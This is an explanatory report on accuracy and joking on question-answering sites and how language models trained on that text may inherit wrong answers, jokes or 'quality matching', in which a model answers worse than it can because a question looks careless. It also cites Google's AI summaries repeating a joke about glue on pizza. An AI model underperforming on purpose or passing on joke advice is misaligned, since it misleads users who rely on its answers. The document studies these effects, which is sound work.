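# What studies of human question-answering sites reveal about behavior models inherit

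## Question-answering sites, pretraining and what it means to inherit a behavior

On a question-answering site, members of the public post questions and other members answer them, usually without pay. Yahoo! Answers, which ran in English from 2005 to 2021, took questions on almost anything. Stack Overflow covers programming, and Reddit, a general discussion site, hosts many forums that work in much the same way. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from text posted on such sites. Some of that text is wrong, some is a joke, and the care that went into it varies widely. A model that learns facts from these pages may also pick up the habits of the people who wrote them.

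### How the sites work

*A Survey of Community Question Answering* (Patra, 2017) describes how these sites usually work. Somebody posts a question, and moderators may check it. Other members post answers and vote each other's answers up or down, and the asker may mark one answer as the best. A post's score is its up-votes minus its down-votes. Researchers often use this score as a stand-in for quality, but it measures approval. Patra notes that memes and sarcastic one-liners often collect many up-votes without answering the question. To measure answer accuracy, meaning whether an answer is factually correct, someone has to look the matter up separately.

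The asker's choice also has a weakness, since the asker did not know the answer. On Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, askers "accept" the answer that solved their problem or dealt with it most thoroughly, according to the help pages on Meta Stack Exchange. Acceptance is decent evidence that a piece of code works, because the asker can run it, but for a question about medieval history it mostly shows that the asker was satisfied.

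Sites also differ in who may answer, how they are rewarded and how actively the site is moderated. At Google Answers (2002–2006), askers offered between $2 and $200, and only researchers selected by Google could give an official answer. *Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008) contrasts this with Yahoo! Answers, which let any registered user answer and rewarded them with points and levels. Moderators were active and visible at Ask MetaFilter, while Yahoo! rarely intervened.

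*Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers* (Adamic, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) collected one month of data from Yahoo! Answers, an open site, and found 8,452,337 answers to 1,178,983 questions. The site's busier categories fell into three groups: factual questions, requests for advice, and discussion. In the Jokes and Riddles category, people posted jokes as questions and most replies were short reactions, so a joking reply was not always out of place. One programming question asked how to read a binary file in C and drew two answers, a single line naming a function and eight lines of code. The asker picked the code as best, but a model that trains on that page learns from both answers.

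Much of this text is now old. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* ("Stack Overflow below 1,000 questions a month"), reports 207,169 new questions on the site in March 2014 and 969 in September 2026. The counts exclude deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper.

Three habits of human answerers matter for models: they sometimes get facts wrong, they sometimes answer as a joke, and they work harder on some questions than on others. Answerer effort is the work that goes into an answer, which researchers measure by length, sources, time spent or raters' judgment. Effort can vary widely even on one question. Chen and colleagues chose a question about women's rights in Afghanistan for an experiment because a researcher could spend 20 minutes or five hours on it. Question quality is how clear, complete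 and carefully prepared a question is, which researchers measure using votes or human coders. If people put less effort into answering low-quality questions, the archive will contain many careless questions with poor answers.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the word the writer used, then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that word a little more probable. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. To generate text, a program picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

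This procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose the same question appears a hundred times, with 70 people answering "yes" and 30 answering "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that gives "yes" 0.99 and "no" 0.01 has an average penalty of 1.39, even if "yes" is the right answer. So a model gets the lowest penalty by matching how often people write each answer. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) state in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* that, in general, minimizing the penalty is equivalent to minimizing a standard measure of distance between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. An exact match is an idealized limit,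 and how well it represents people at large depends on which text the developer collected.

A model can predict answers better than overall frequencies allow by using clues in the preceding text about who will write them. These clues include the name of the site, the category, the spelling of the question and the tone of earlier replies. Training favors using them because they improve prediction. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a web forum, where a model has to simulate the participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions, to predict how a discussion continues. A persona, in this sense, is the kind of speaker or writer whose text the model is producing.

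Post-training is the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers use example answers, human or AI judgments of the model's own answers, and tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. Most of the material is dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and training makes the Assistant's replies more likely to be helpful and accurate. A pretrained model can serve as a rough assistant without post-training. Marks and colleagues describe one method, which places fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request and lets the model continue the pattern.

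### A mixture of answerers

The dependence on who is answering fits in one line:

P(answer | question) = sum over types of P(type | question) × P(answer | type, question)

The left side is the probability of a given answer to a given question. On the right, P(type | question) is the chance that a certain type of person is answering, and P(answer | type, question) is the chance that such a person would write that answer. Kang and colleagues write this as an integral because they let the "type" be any combination of a writer's beliefs, emotions and goals.

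The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose three types of people answer questions on a site, and careful and careless questions attract them in different proportions.

| Type of answerer | Share of answers to a careful question | Share of answers to a careless question | How often right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 60% | 20% | 90% |
| Guesser | 35% | 60% | 40% |
| Joker | 5% | 20% | 0% |

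A model that has learned these proportions answers a careful question correctly with probability 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.68. For a careless question, the probability is 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.42. The model has the same knowledge in both cases, since the expert's answer is available to it each time. Accuracy falls by 26 percentage points only because the weights on the answerers change.

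These figures assume that the program samples from the model's probabilities. If it always takes the most probable answer, the result depends on how many of the wrong answers are the same. Suppose that, because of a popular misconception, guessers are right only 10% of the time and otherwise all give the same false answer. For the careful question, the right answer then has a probability of 0.575 and the misconception 0.315, so the program gives the right answer. For the careless question, the right answer has a probability of 0.24 and the misconception 0.54, so the program would give the false answer every time.

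The example also holds each type's accuracy fixed, although an expert might well answer a careless question hastily. If experts were right only 70% of the time on such questions, the 42% would drop to 38%. Question quality can therefore affect an answer by changing who replies and how much effort a given person makes.

The formula is a rule of probability that holds for any model and any division of people into types, so it is not evidence of anything. Studies need to test whether a model infers the type of answerer from the way a question looks, and whether its answers change as a result.

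### Language models as simulators of writers

Marks and colleagues credit this view to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous author janus (2022) and the computer scientist Jacob Andreas (2022). In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas argues that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the likely author of the text so far, and that these inferences then shape what it writes.

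Andreas illustrates the point with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author, and no article is labeled with its author's type. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% fit an A author, 33% fit a B author and 36% fit only an author who believes everything, close to the mix in the training data. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for A authors, the network produced A statements 89% of the time.

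Real writers don't fall into such neat groups, and Andreas concedes that real models infer authors less cleanly. A 2017 experiment by Alec Radford and colleagues, which Andreas also describes, trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was favorable, agreeing with the hidden rating 92% of the time, and forcing that unit to an extreme value made the generated reviews favorable or hostile. The experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how far it extends, because telling praise from complaint is easier than telling an expert from a confident guesser.

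The persona becomes settled as the program writes the answer because, as Andreas points out, information about the writer builds up with each added word. On the invented site, suppose that half of the jokers' answers open with "lol", compared with one in twenty of the guessers' and none of the experts'. Before the first word, a careless question has a 20% chance of getting a joker. If the program happens to pick "lol" as the opening, that chance rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.03), or about 77%, and the rest of the answer will probably be a joke too.

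*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) separates the simulator, which is the pretrained model plus the procedure for picking words, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to hold beliefs, but the simulator can also produce another character who contradicts them, so on this account it makes little sense to ask what a pretrained model believes. Despite what the word "simulator" might suggest, a model may need to be more capable than the people it imitates in order to predict their words well. For example, someone who multiplies two large primes can easily write down the product followed by its factors, but predicting those factors from the product alone is far harder. A model could therefore have the right answer available and still produce the answer of someone who is guessing.

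Accounts of what post-training does to the mixture differ. *The Persona Selection Model* treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant, which raises the weight of personas that would have given that reply and lowers the weight of the others. Personas that joke or guess would presumably lose most of their weight. But a range of personas remains, and the wording of a question can still change their relative weights. Kang and colleagues go further and argue that post-training makes the persona largely independent of the context. If so, the same persona would answer careless and careful questions, and the 26-point gap would close.

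### Three things a model could inherit

A model inherits a behavior when the text people wrote causes it to do what they did, so resemblance alone does not establish inheritance. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known the correct temperature. A model's wrong answer is ambiguous in the same way. The model may be imitating a person who guesses, even though it would answer correctly under a different prompt, or it may have no better answer.

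The narrowest behavior a model can inherit is a particular answer. Researchers call a false answer an imitative falsehood when a model gives it because the training text makes it likely. A model can repeat a well-worn joke for the same reason. It would be evidence of this kind of inheritance if a model gave the false answer common in its training text more often than false answers that are just as plausible but rare there. Stronger evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes that answer.

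A model could instead inherit a rate, so that it is wrong or joking about as often as people are. Testing this requires a representative set of questions and the same standard for checking human and model answers. Questions chosen because people get them wrong would exaggerate the rate. Even a close match could be a coincidence, because a small model makes many mistakes from lack of knowledge. The evidence for inheritance is much stronger if changing the share of wrong or joking answers in the training text also changes the model's rate.

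The third possibility is that answer quality depends on the question, as it may for people. In quality matching, a model gives a worse answer than it could because the question or the earlier text looks careless or unskilled. This can occur without the other two. If half the questions on the invented site are careful, the site's overall accuracy is 55%. A model that is right 55% of the time on both careful and careless questions has the site's error rate but no quality matching. One that is right on 95% of careful questions and 90% of careless ones shows some quality matching, even though its error rate is far below the site's.

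To test for this behavior, researchers can ask the same question in a careful and a careless form and compare the accuracy of the answers. Both versions must mean the same thing, and the model must be able to answer the careful one correctly. Accuracy could still drop simply because bad spelling and missing details make a question harder to understand. One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the question unchanged and make only the surrounding text look unskilled. Another is to keep the careless wording and add a sign that an expert is answering. If accuracy recovers, the model had understood the question.

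## Audits of how accurate human answers are

To judge whether a model is wrong about as often as people are, we need to know how often people are wrong. Researchers measure this with audits, checking answers against a reference source, an answer key or a set of rules. They have audited general sites, health answers and programming answers. They report that between 6% (for one kind of encryption code) and 83% (for an odd labeling task) of answers were bad, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team asked and what it counted as an error.

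### Questions with known answers

In *Internet-Scale Collection of Human-Reviewed Data*, Su, Pavlov and colleagues (2007) took 81 questions they already had answers to and posted them on Yahoo! Answers. They worked at Yahoo! and wanted to know whether the public could label data for the company's shopping and travel pages. Some questions showed two hotel listings and asked whether they described the same business. Others gave a product description and asked for the brand, the model, or whether the product was for adults or children.

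The team had already given the same questions to workers on an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The workers answered them as an unpaid test that could qualify them for similar tasks paying one cent each. The last column of the table gives workers' accuracy on those paid tasks when anyone could take part, whether or not they had taken the test.

| Task | Correct answers, Yahoo! Answers | Workers' mean score, same questions | Correct answers, paid tasks |
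|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two hotel listings | 45% | 91% | 76% |
| Adult or child product | 28% | 43% | 94% |
| Name the brand | 51% | 71% | 68% |
| Name the model | 17% | 35% | 68% |

People rarely ask a question-answering site questions like these, such as whether two hotel records match, and the questions usually contained the information needed to answer them. The scores therefore depend more on attention and willingness than on knowledge, and popular misconceptions have little effect on them.

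The answer key is also suspect. Su and colleagues found mistakes in their reference data. For example, the "correct" model name for one pair of children's shoes included the brand and the words "Infants & Toddlers". In the adult-or-child task, Yahoo! Answers scored 28%, below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among the three options, although some replies named none of the options. The workers scored only 43% on the same 21 questions but 94% on 300 paid questions of the same kind. Su and colleagues attribute the 94% to a few prolific and unusually accurate workers, but the gap is so wide that the test questions were probably also harder or less clear.

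These problems affect the comparison between the two groups less than they affect the percentages, because both groups answered the same questions and were graded with the same key. Yahoo! Answers scored lower on all four tasks. The workers had a reason to try because they expected to be graded, and on two of the tasks they clicked a button instead of writing a reply. Either difference could have helped them, and the study can't separate the two effects. Harper, Raban and colleagues (2008), in *Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites*, also found that answers were typically better at Google Answers, where askers paid, than at free sites.

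Su and colleagues read every Yahoo! Answers reply in their study. About 1% were spam, 4% were unhelpful remarks such as "who cares?", and 13% didn't directly answer the question. One person, asked for a brand, replied that the product was an air conditioner. The averages in the paper imply about 230 replies, of which roughly 38% were correct. If the categories don't overlap, about 44% addressed the question but got it wrong. That is about nine times the share that were spam or unhelpful remarks, though the tasks gave people little to joke about. In 8% of replies, people gave useful information that nobody had asked for. One person phoned the number in a hotel listing and learned that the hotel had changed franchise.

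Combining replies on Yahoo! Answers did not help much. The majority answer was correct for 45% of the hotel questions, 24% of the adult-or-child questions, 50% of the brand questions and 20% of the model questions, close to the accuracy of single replies. Questions there drew only two to four free-text replies on average, so a majority often meant little. Among the paid workers, majority voting raised accuracy in all eleven experiments.

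### Ordinary questions on four sites

*Answer Reliability on Q&A Sites* (2010), by the information scientist Pnina Shachaf, covers questions that people had asked for their own reasons. Shachaf coded 1,522 threads, each a question with all its answers, from Yahoo! Answers, Amazon's site Askville, WikiAnswers, and the Wikipedia Reference Desk, where volunteers answer questions on any subject.

| Site | Threads | Threads with an answer | Accurate, all answers together | Accurate, "best answer" only |
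|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | 584 | 497 | 32% | 37% |
| Askville | 256 | 189 | 47% | 50% |
| WikiAnswers | 605 | 99 | 53% | no such mark |
| Wikipedia Reference Desk | 77 | 74 | 56% | no such mark |

Shachaf defined accuracy only as "a correct response" and found one in 32% of Yahoo! Answers threads. The other 68% did not necessarily contain false information. The coding scheme has no category for requests for opinions, which have no correct response. Adamic and colleagues found that advice and discussion fill many of the busier categories on Yahoo! Answers, so the low figure may partly reflect what people ask there.

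*The paradox of expertise* (Shachaf, 2009), an earlier analysis of the Wikipedia Reference Desk, covered 77 questions and 357 responses. *Wikipedia Reference Desk quality analyzed* (Phoebe, 2010), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, gives the results for factual questions whose accuracy the coders could judge: 55% of answers were accurate, 26% were inaccurate, and the volunteers reached no consensus on 18%. Although 45% of answers did not count as accurate, only about a quarter were wrong. Shachaf reused these 77 threads, from April 2007, in the four-site comparison, so the 56% found there does not confirm the earlier result. The other three sites' questions date from a single day in September 2008.

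The statistics in the four-site study are also weak. Shachaf reports that accuracy differed among the sites with p = .07, which misses the usual cutoff of .05. This means that differences at least this large would arise about 7% of the time if the sites were equally accurate. But the calculation looks wrong. It uses a sample of 400, although 859 threads had answers, and the paper's results for "best answers" on Yahoo! Answers can be reproduced exactly by treating each percentage as a count out of 100. A standard comparison of the four accuracy figures, treated the same way, gives a p-value of about .003. The reported .07 is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the differences between sites, though the loose definition of accuracy and the mix of questions are still good reasons for caution.

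More answers made a thread more complete but not more accurate. On Yahoo! Answers, Shachaf found a complete answer in 75% of threads when considering all the replies together, against 60% for the "best answer" alone. The share with a source or link was 25% against 9%. Accuracy was slightly lower for the whole thread. Extra replies can fill gaps, but they can also contradict a correct reply. *A Comparative Assessment of Answer Quality on Four Question Answering Sites* (Shachaf, 2011; also cited under the name Fichman) covers the same four sites, so it adds little independent support.

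Shachaf concluded in 2009 that Wikipedia's Reference Desk, with accuracy of around 55%, was about as good as library reference services. The comparison is rough. The usual accuracy figure for librarians is also 55%, but Phoebe traces it to studies of in-person service in the 1980s, two decades before the Wikipedia sample. Shachaf also points out in *Social reference and library reference services* that libraries may get different questions. The result holds only for the volunteers as a group. Questions drew 4.6 responses on average, and a single volunteer's message was not as good as a librarian's answer.

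In *Quality and clarity of health information on Q&A sites*, by Chu, Huang and colleagues (2018), nurses and library professionals rated 238 health answers from Yahoo! Answers, 126 in English and 112 in Chinese, and found 46% to be of poor quality. This is not an error rate, because accuracy was only one of eight criteria, which also included readability, completeness and the absence of advertising. A reassuring answer may be bad medical advice, and Chu and colleagues suspect that quality is low partly because people use health answers to comfort each other as well as to inform.

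### Code on Stack Overflow

Programming answers are easier to audit because a researcher can compare code with fixed rules. But each audit looks for one kind of defect, and code with that defect may still do what the asker wanted.

In *Are code examples on an online Q&A forum reliable?* (2018), Tianyi Zhang and four colleagues checked Stack Overflow posts for misuse of programming interfaces, the commands through which one program uses another. They built a tool that learns the usual ways of using an interface from projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and then looked for posts that departed from them. Chen, Fischer and colleagues report in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) that 31% of the posts misused an interface. Some departures from normal usage are harmless, so not all of these posts would necessarily cause a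 program to fail.

Researchers have examined security more closely. Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, assessed the security of 1,360 code snippets from answers about Android. Two reviewers inspected the code, and a third settled disagreements. They rated 420 snippets (31%) insecure. Chen and colleagues examined 1,429 answers containing Java security code and found 644 (45%) insecure.

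The two results are closer than they look. Fischer and colleagues counted 342 pieces of code as secure because they had nothing to do with security. Without those, the insecure share rises to about 41%. Chen and colleagues also applied stricter rules, such as rejecting an aging method called SHA1 for digital signatures, which the earlier team accepted. Their sample was narrower, too. They included only code that appeared on the site in at least two similar copies, and those answers had more views than the ones they left out. The two audits are also not fully independent, since Felix Fischer worked on both and Chen and colleagues reused criteria from the earlier one.

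Accuracy varied more by topic than by audit. Chen and colleagues found that 70% of answers about SSL and TLS, the protocols that protect connections to websites, were insecure. The share was 46% for symmetric encryption, where both sides use the same key, and 29% for hash functions, which turn data into short fingerprints. For asymmetric encryption, which uses a public and a private key, it was 6%.

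The figure for SSL and TLS is high because an insecure change quickly fixes a common error. When an app can't connect to a server, the cause is often a problem with the server's certificate, the file that proves its identity. Making the app accept every certificate removes the error, but it also removes the protection against impostors. Fischer and colleagues found many pieces of code that replaced the standard certificate check with a custom one, and every replacement was empty.

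Error rates also changed over time. In Chen and colleagues' sample, most answers from 2008, 2009 and 2011 were insecure, compared with 41% to 47% in the other years up to 2017. Of the 17 insecure answers from 2008 and 2009, six used the MD5 hash function and four used the first version of TLS. Chen and colleagues say the weaknesses of both became known later. Another six accepted all certificates, which was never safe. Across the whole sample, secure answers were only slightly more recent than insecure ones.

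An answer can also become wrong over time without being edited. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated" and found 52,177 answers that readers had apparently flagged as obsolete. In a hand-checked sample, 75% of the flags were justified. For 58% of the flagged answers, the comment appeared within a day of the answer, which suggests that the advice was already out of date when it was posted. The share is probably lower among obsolete answers in general, because people read and comment most while a thread is new, and an answer that goes out of date five years later may never get a comment.

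Authors seldom updated their obsolete answers. In a sample of 669 answers that were in fact obsolete, 20.5% received an update, after an average of 119 days. Still, 64% of the flagged answers worked for people with older software.

Counting flags badly understates how common old information is. Readers had flagged only 0.36% of answers about Node.js, the topic with the highest rate. But when Zhang and colleagues checked references to RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, they found that 10,793 of the 21,591 answers that mentioned one (50%) cited a version that a newer document had replaced. Users had updated only 611 of those answers. Citing an old standard does not make everything in an answer wrong.

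*Exploring Researchers' Interest in Stack Overflow* (Meldrum, Licorish and Savarimuthu, 2020) describes another audit, of Java code from the site that also appears in open-source projects. The audit classed 66% of the pieces as outdated and just over 5% as buggy. The paper also graded 58 programming studies, which met only 58% of its quality criteria on average, and this is a reason to treat the whole literature with some care.

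All the answers in these security and obsolescence audits date from 2017 or earlier, when Stack Overflow was far busier than it is now. They are a fair sample of the kind of text in the archive, but they can't be used to judge the accuracy of the few people who still answer questions there.

### Votes, acceptance and accuracy

The sites' own ratings barely help readers avoid insecure answers or help developers exclude them from training data. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure code in answers had an average score of 4.4, only slightly lower than the 4.8 for secure code. The insecure answers also had almost twice as many views.

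Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found a higher average score for insecure answers (14) than for secure ones (5). This is weak evidence that voters preferred insecure code, because a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot. A rank test, which compares typical answers in each group, showed no sign that insecure answers scored higher (p = .97). Insecure code scored clearly higher only among answers about random numbers, which made up about 2% of the sample. Insecure answers also tended to be slightly older, so they had more time to collect votes. The safest reading is that scores carry almost no information about security.

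Acceptance by the asker was no better a sign of security. Of the 536 accepted answers in the sample, 239 (44.6%) were insecure, compared with 45.4% of the answers that nobody accepted. Reputation was a slightly better sign. Among answers from "trusted users", who had earned at least 20,000 points for past contributions, 34% were insecure. One of these users posted nearly the same encryption code in two threads, secure in one and insecure in the other, because the askers had requested different settings. The user did not mention the weakness in either thread.

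Voters may upvote insecure code without being careless, because they can see whether code runs, and code that skips a security check often runs better than code that performs it. Warnings don't reliably lower the score. Fischer and colleagues report an average score of 15.5 for insecure answers with a security warning in the comments and 6.2 for those without one. Their average for all insecure answers is 4.4, which is lower than both and therefore impossible if the three figures describe the same set, so the exact values are not very reliable. Popular answers also attract more readers who might leave a warning, which could explain some of the difference.

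On general sites the marks are only slightly more informative. In Shachaf's data, choosing the "best answer" instead of the whole thread raised accuracy by five percentage points on Yahoo! Answers and three on Askville. In the study by Chu and colleagues, the users' choice of best health answer matched the professionals' choice 60% of the time. How good that is depends on how many answers each question had; with two, a random pick would match half the time.

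Some best answers were chosen for reasons unrelated to accuracy. An early Slate review of Yahoo! Answers describes a question about the customs and beliefs of Native Americans that received 97 answers, some of them knowledgeable, but the one marked as best was "American pie". The reviewer found answers about physics consistently good and those in several other fields unreliable. The site gave two points for any answer and ten for a best answer, so a member could earn as much from five careless answers as from one best answer.

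Stack Overflow's points may also encourage users to post answers that don't fit the question. Chen and colleagues looked at 103 cases in which a user had posted nearly the same code in different threads, and in 46 the code did not directly answer the question. They found no sign that anyone was trying to mislead. Users seemed to be reusing their code to answer more questions.

Copying also makes errors more common in the archive. The largest group of insecure code that Chen and colleagues found was 32 similar snippets that accept any certificate. Askers had accepted 13 of the answers. Only one answer warned against using the code in a real product, and comments under six others mentioned the danger. Pretraining favors common answers, so on this topic it favors the unsafe one, and the votes give little sign that it is wrong.

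## Studies of joke answers and unserious questions

Most of the accuracy audits counted jokes simply as incorrect answers. Counting them separately requires reading whole threads and judging what each writer meant, and there seems to be no good count for any of the large sites. For Yahoo! Answers, the nearest figure is Su and colleagues' 4% for unhelpful remarks, joking or not. Researchers complained in a grant description listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, that too many questions get sarcastic or insulting answers, but they based this on a casual look at the sites.

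### Humor in Reddit threads

The best counts come from Reddit. For *Characterizing Online Discussion Using Coarse Discourse Sequences*, Zhang, Culbertson and Paritosh (2017) sampled threads posted up to May 2016 and paid 25 people to label the comments by function, such as question, answer, agreement or humor. Three people labeled each comment, and the team analyzed the 101,525 comments on which a majority agreed. The humor label was for comments that were mainly jokes, puns or sarcasm and weren't meant to add information.

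Humor made up 2.4% of the comments overall, 2.1% in threads that opened with text and 6.6% in threads that opened with a link to a picture, video or web page. Link threads made up 69% of the pool, but the team drew nine-tenths of its sample from text threads because they contain more questions. If both kinds of thread are equally long, weighting the two rates by each kind's share of the pool gives about 5%, so 2.4% is probably too low for Reddit as a whole. Text threads are the better guide to question-answering, since 82% of them opened with a question, compared with 17% of link threads.

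Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of replies to questions were humorous, but it was at most about 6% of direct replies in the 7,150 threads that opened with a question. In those threads, 88% of direct replies were answers and 6% were further questions. The rest covers all the other labels, including humor, thanks and disagreement.

The ceiling applies only to the label, though, and a joke can also be an answer. The labelers marked 64% of comments as answers on both r/shittyadvice, a forum for deliberately terrible advice, and r/AskReddit, where people ask the whole site open-ended questions. They were following their instructions to identify what a comment did in the conversation, so the 88% includes an unknown number of joke answers.

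The labelers also disagreed a lot about humor. Their agreement was 0.34 for humor and 0.79 for answers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many of the disputed comments were silly or sarcastic in ways that were hard to recognize without context. The team dropped about an eighth of all comments, mostly because no label had a majority, and this probably removed a larger share of the jokes than of the plain answers.

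The team also left out every thread with a deleted comment, because replies to missing text are hard to interpret. On a forum where moderators delete jokes, this excludes the threads in which people joked.

### Conversational and informational questions

Harper, Moy and Konstan (2009) distinguished informational questions from conversational ones, which helps show which questions are more likely to invite jokes. *Implicit Dimension Identification in User-Generated Text with LSTM Networks* (Makarenkov, Guy and colleagues, 2019) explains that people ask informational questions to get facts or advice, and conversational questions to start a discussion, collect opinions or express themselves. The wording doesn't always reveal the difference. Makarenkov and colleagues consider a question about who was ultimately responsible for an oil spill probably conversational because it has no final answer,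 even though it looks like a request for a fact.

Conversational questions are a large part of the archive. Harper, Moy and Konstan classed 61.2% of questions as informational, though their data included only 151 labeled questions from Yahoo! Answers. Makarenkov and colleagues repeated the classification with 4,016 Yahoo! Answers questions from 2006 to 2016 and found that 55.6% were informational. They excluded borderline cases by keeping only questions on which two labelers agreed, and they sampled only questions that had not been deleted.

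Gardelli and Weber (2012), in *Why do you ask this?*, found nearly the same split on Yahoo! Answers, with 265 informational questions and 202 conversational ones. On WikiAnswers the split was 358 to 95. Members there edited a shared answer instead of posting separate replies, which leaves less room for conversation and lets the next editor remove a joke.

Whether a question is conversational depends heavily on its topic. Gardelli and Weber reported that 93.8% of Yahoo! Answers questions about family and relationships were conversational, compared with 76.7% for pets, 3.9% for computers and 2.0% for science and mathematics. These percentages must come from the classifier they trained, because 467 hand-labeled questions are too few to produce a figure like 2.0% for a single topic. The classifier used the topic as one of its inputs, so it may well exaggerate the differences between topics.

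None of these studies counted jokes, so it is an inference that jokes are more common in replies to conversational questions. There is some support for it. Humor was three times as common in Reddit's link threads, which seldom open with a question, as in its text threads, and the Jokes and Riddles category on Yahoo! Answers is also consistent with it. If the inference is right, many jokes answer questions that have no correct answer, and a model that learned this pattern would joke mainly where a joke is a normal reply. Jokes in reply to questions about medicine or wiring would be rarer but more harmful.

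### Joking questions about products

Jokes also depend on what a question is about. In *Humor Detection in Product Question Answering Systems*, Ziser, Kravi and Carmel (2020), who worked at Amazon, studied questions that shoppers had posted about products. They had three to seven people check each question in a set of joking ones and kept those on which at least 70% agreed. The final dataset had 9,571 joking questions and an equal number of serious ones.

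Shoppers joked most about products that were odd or absurdly expensive. One asked whether a can of unicorn meat was kosher, and another asked which organ to sell to pay for a luxury cooler. Toys, which included adult toys, drew many joking questions, while computers and electronics drew few. A banana slicer had attracted so much joking that one shopper began a sincere question about it with "Seriously, though". But of the products with any joking question in the data, 84.8% had just one.

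The team then trained classifiers to tell joking questions from serious ones. When the serious questions came from products chosen at random, the best classifier was right 90.8% of the time. Part of this accuracy came from recognizing the product, since a network given only the product's title was right 74% of the time. To remove this shortcut, the team paired each joking question with a serious one about the same product, and the best accuracy fell to 84.4%. A much simpler method that used only the question's words and word pairs reached 82.1%, so most of the remaining evidence was in the wording. A language model could use the same clues to infer that a question is a joke and that a joking reply is likely.

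Ziser and colleagues studied joking questions but did not measure joking answers. A joking question may well get a joking answer, but it may also get a serious one. Their data also can't be used to estimate how common joking questions are, because they built each dataset so that half the questions were jokes. That choice makes the classifier look more useful for counting joking questions than it would be. If 2% of all questions were jokes and the classifier was right 90.8% of the time on both joking and serious questions, only about one in six of the questions it flagged would be a joke.

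### Votes, best answers and moderation

Jokes seem to have had a better chance of being rewarded when the asker cared less about accuracy. In *Get your chatfilter at Answerbag* (2010), an Ask MetaFilter discussion, one member quotes a summary of a 2007 study by Kim and colleagues on how askers choose best answers. Askers who wanted information valued clarity and accuracy, while those who wanted opinions valued agreement or emotional support. Gardelli and Weber likewise cite research in which social and emotional reasons were especially prominent for requests for opinions and suggestions. Agreement and emotional support aren't humor, so these findings don't establish how often a joke won.

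Votes seem to favor jokes more generally. Marsh (2016), in *People seem to really enjoy the mix of humour and intelligence*, describes humor as vital for getting up-votes across Reddit, whose front page is often full of funny discussions, but doesn't support this with a count. By default, Reddit shows the comments with the most up-votes first, so readers see a popular joke before a correct answer with fewer votes. Marsh did count likes on a science page on Facebook, where the 24 humorous posts in March 2015 averaged 128,000 likes, against 95,000 for all 158 posts. Among the funny posts, simple jokes got the most likes and those that led to informative articles got the fewest. But these were posts by a popular page, and people may judge replies to a question differently.

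For this reason, the rules of r/science and r/askscience, two very large science forums on Reddit, strongly discourage jokes. Marsh read the threads in which members debated the rules and found that most who commented on the ban on jokes supported it. They worried that jokes would collect votes and push good answers down the page, especially in threads with many comments, though many thought an occasional joke improved a discussion. Some jokes stayed up anyway because nobody reported them.

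Ask MetaFilter intervened earlier, at the question stage, with rules against "chatfilter", its members' word for questions posted only to start a conversation. In *Get your chatfilter at Answerbag*, members discuss an example in which the writer asks which band should get its own edition of a video game and which musician the reader would want to be. One member said they would certainly have reported it because there was no problem to solve.

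Moderation changes what a model can learn from a forum. If moderators delete a joke before anyone copies the thread, the copy contains only the serious replies, while an earlier copy would include the joke. Marsh doesn't report how many jokes moderators removed or how quickly, so the amount of joking these forums would have passed on without moderation can't be calculated. The surviving text is what matters for training, but it is a poor guide to how often people try to joke on a strict forum.

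### Jokes without a marker

Reddit users sometimes add "/s" to a comment to show that it is sarcastic. *Examining structural and semantic predictors of announced sarcasm on r/AskReddit* gives a reason not to count jokes by searching for this tag. People were more likely to use it when they wrote about social and moral topics such as politics or race, while cues in the text that imitate tone of voice were inconsistent predictors. The likely explanation is that people announce their sarcasm when a misunderstanding would harm them socially.

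Tagged comments are therefore a skewed sample. Writers have a strong reason to label a sarcastic remark about race, but little to lose by leaving silly cooking advice unlabeled. One old Reddit joke about cooking suggested putting glue on pizza, and Google's AI search summaries later repeated it as advice.

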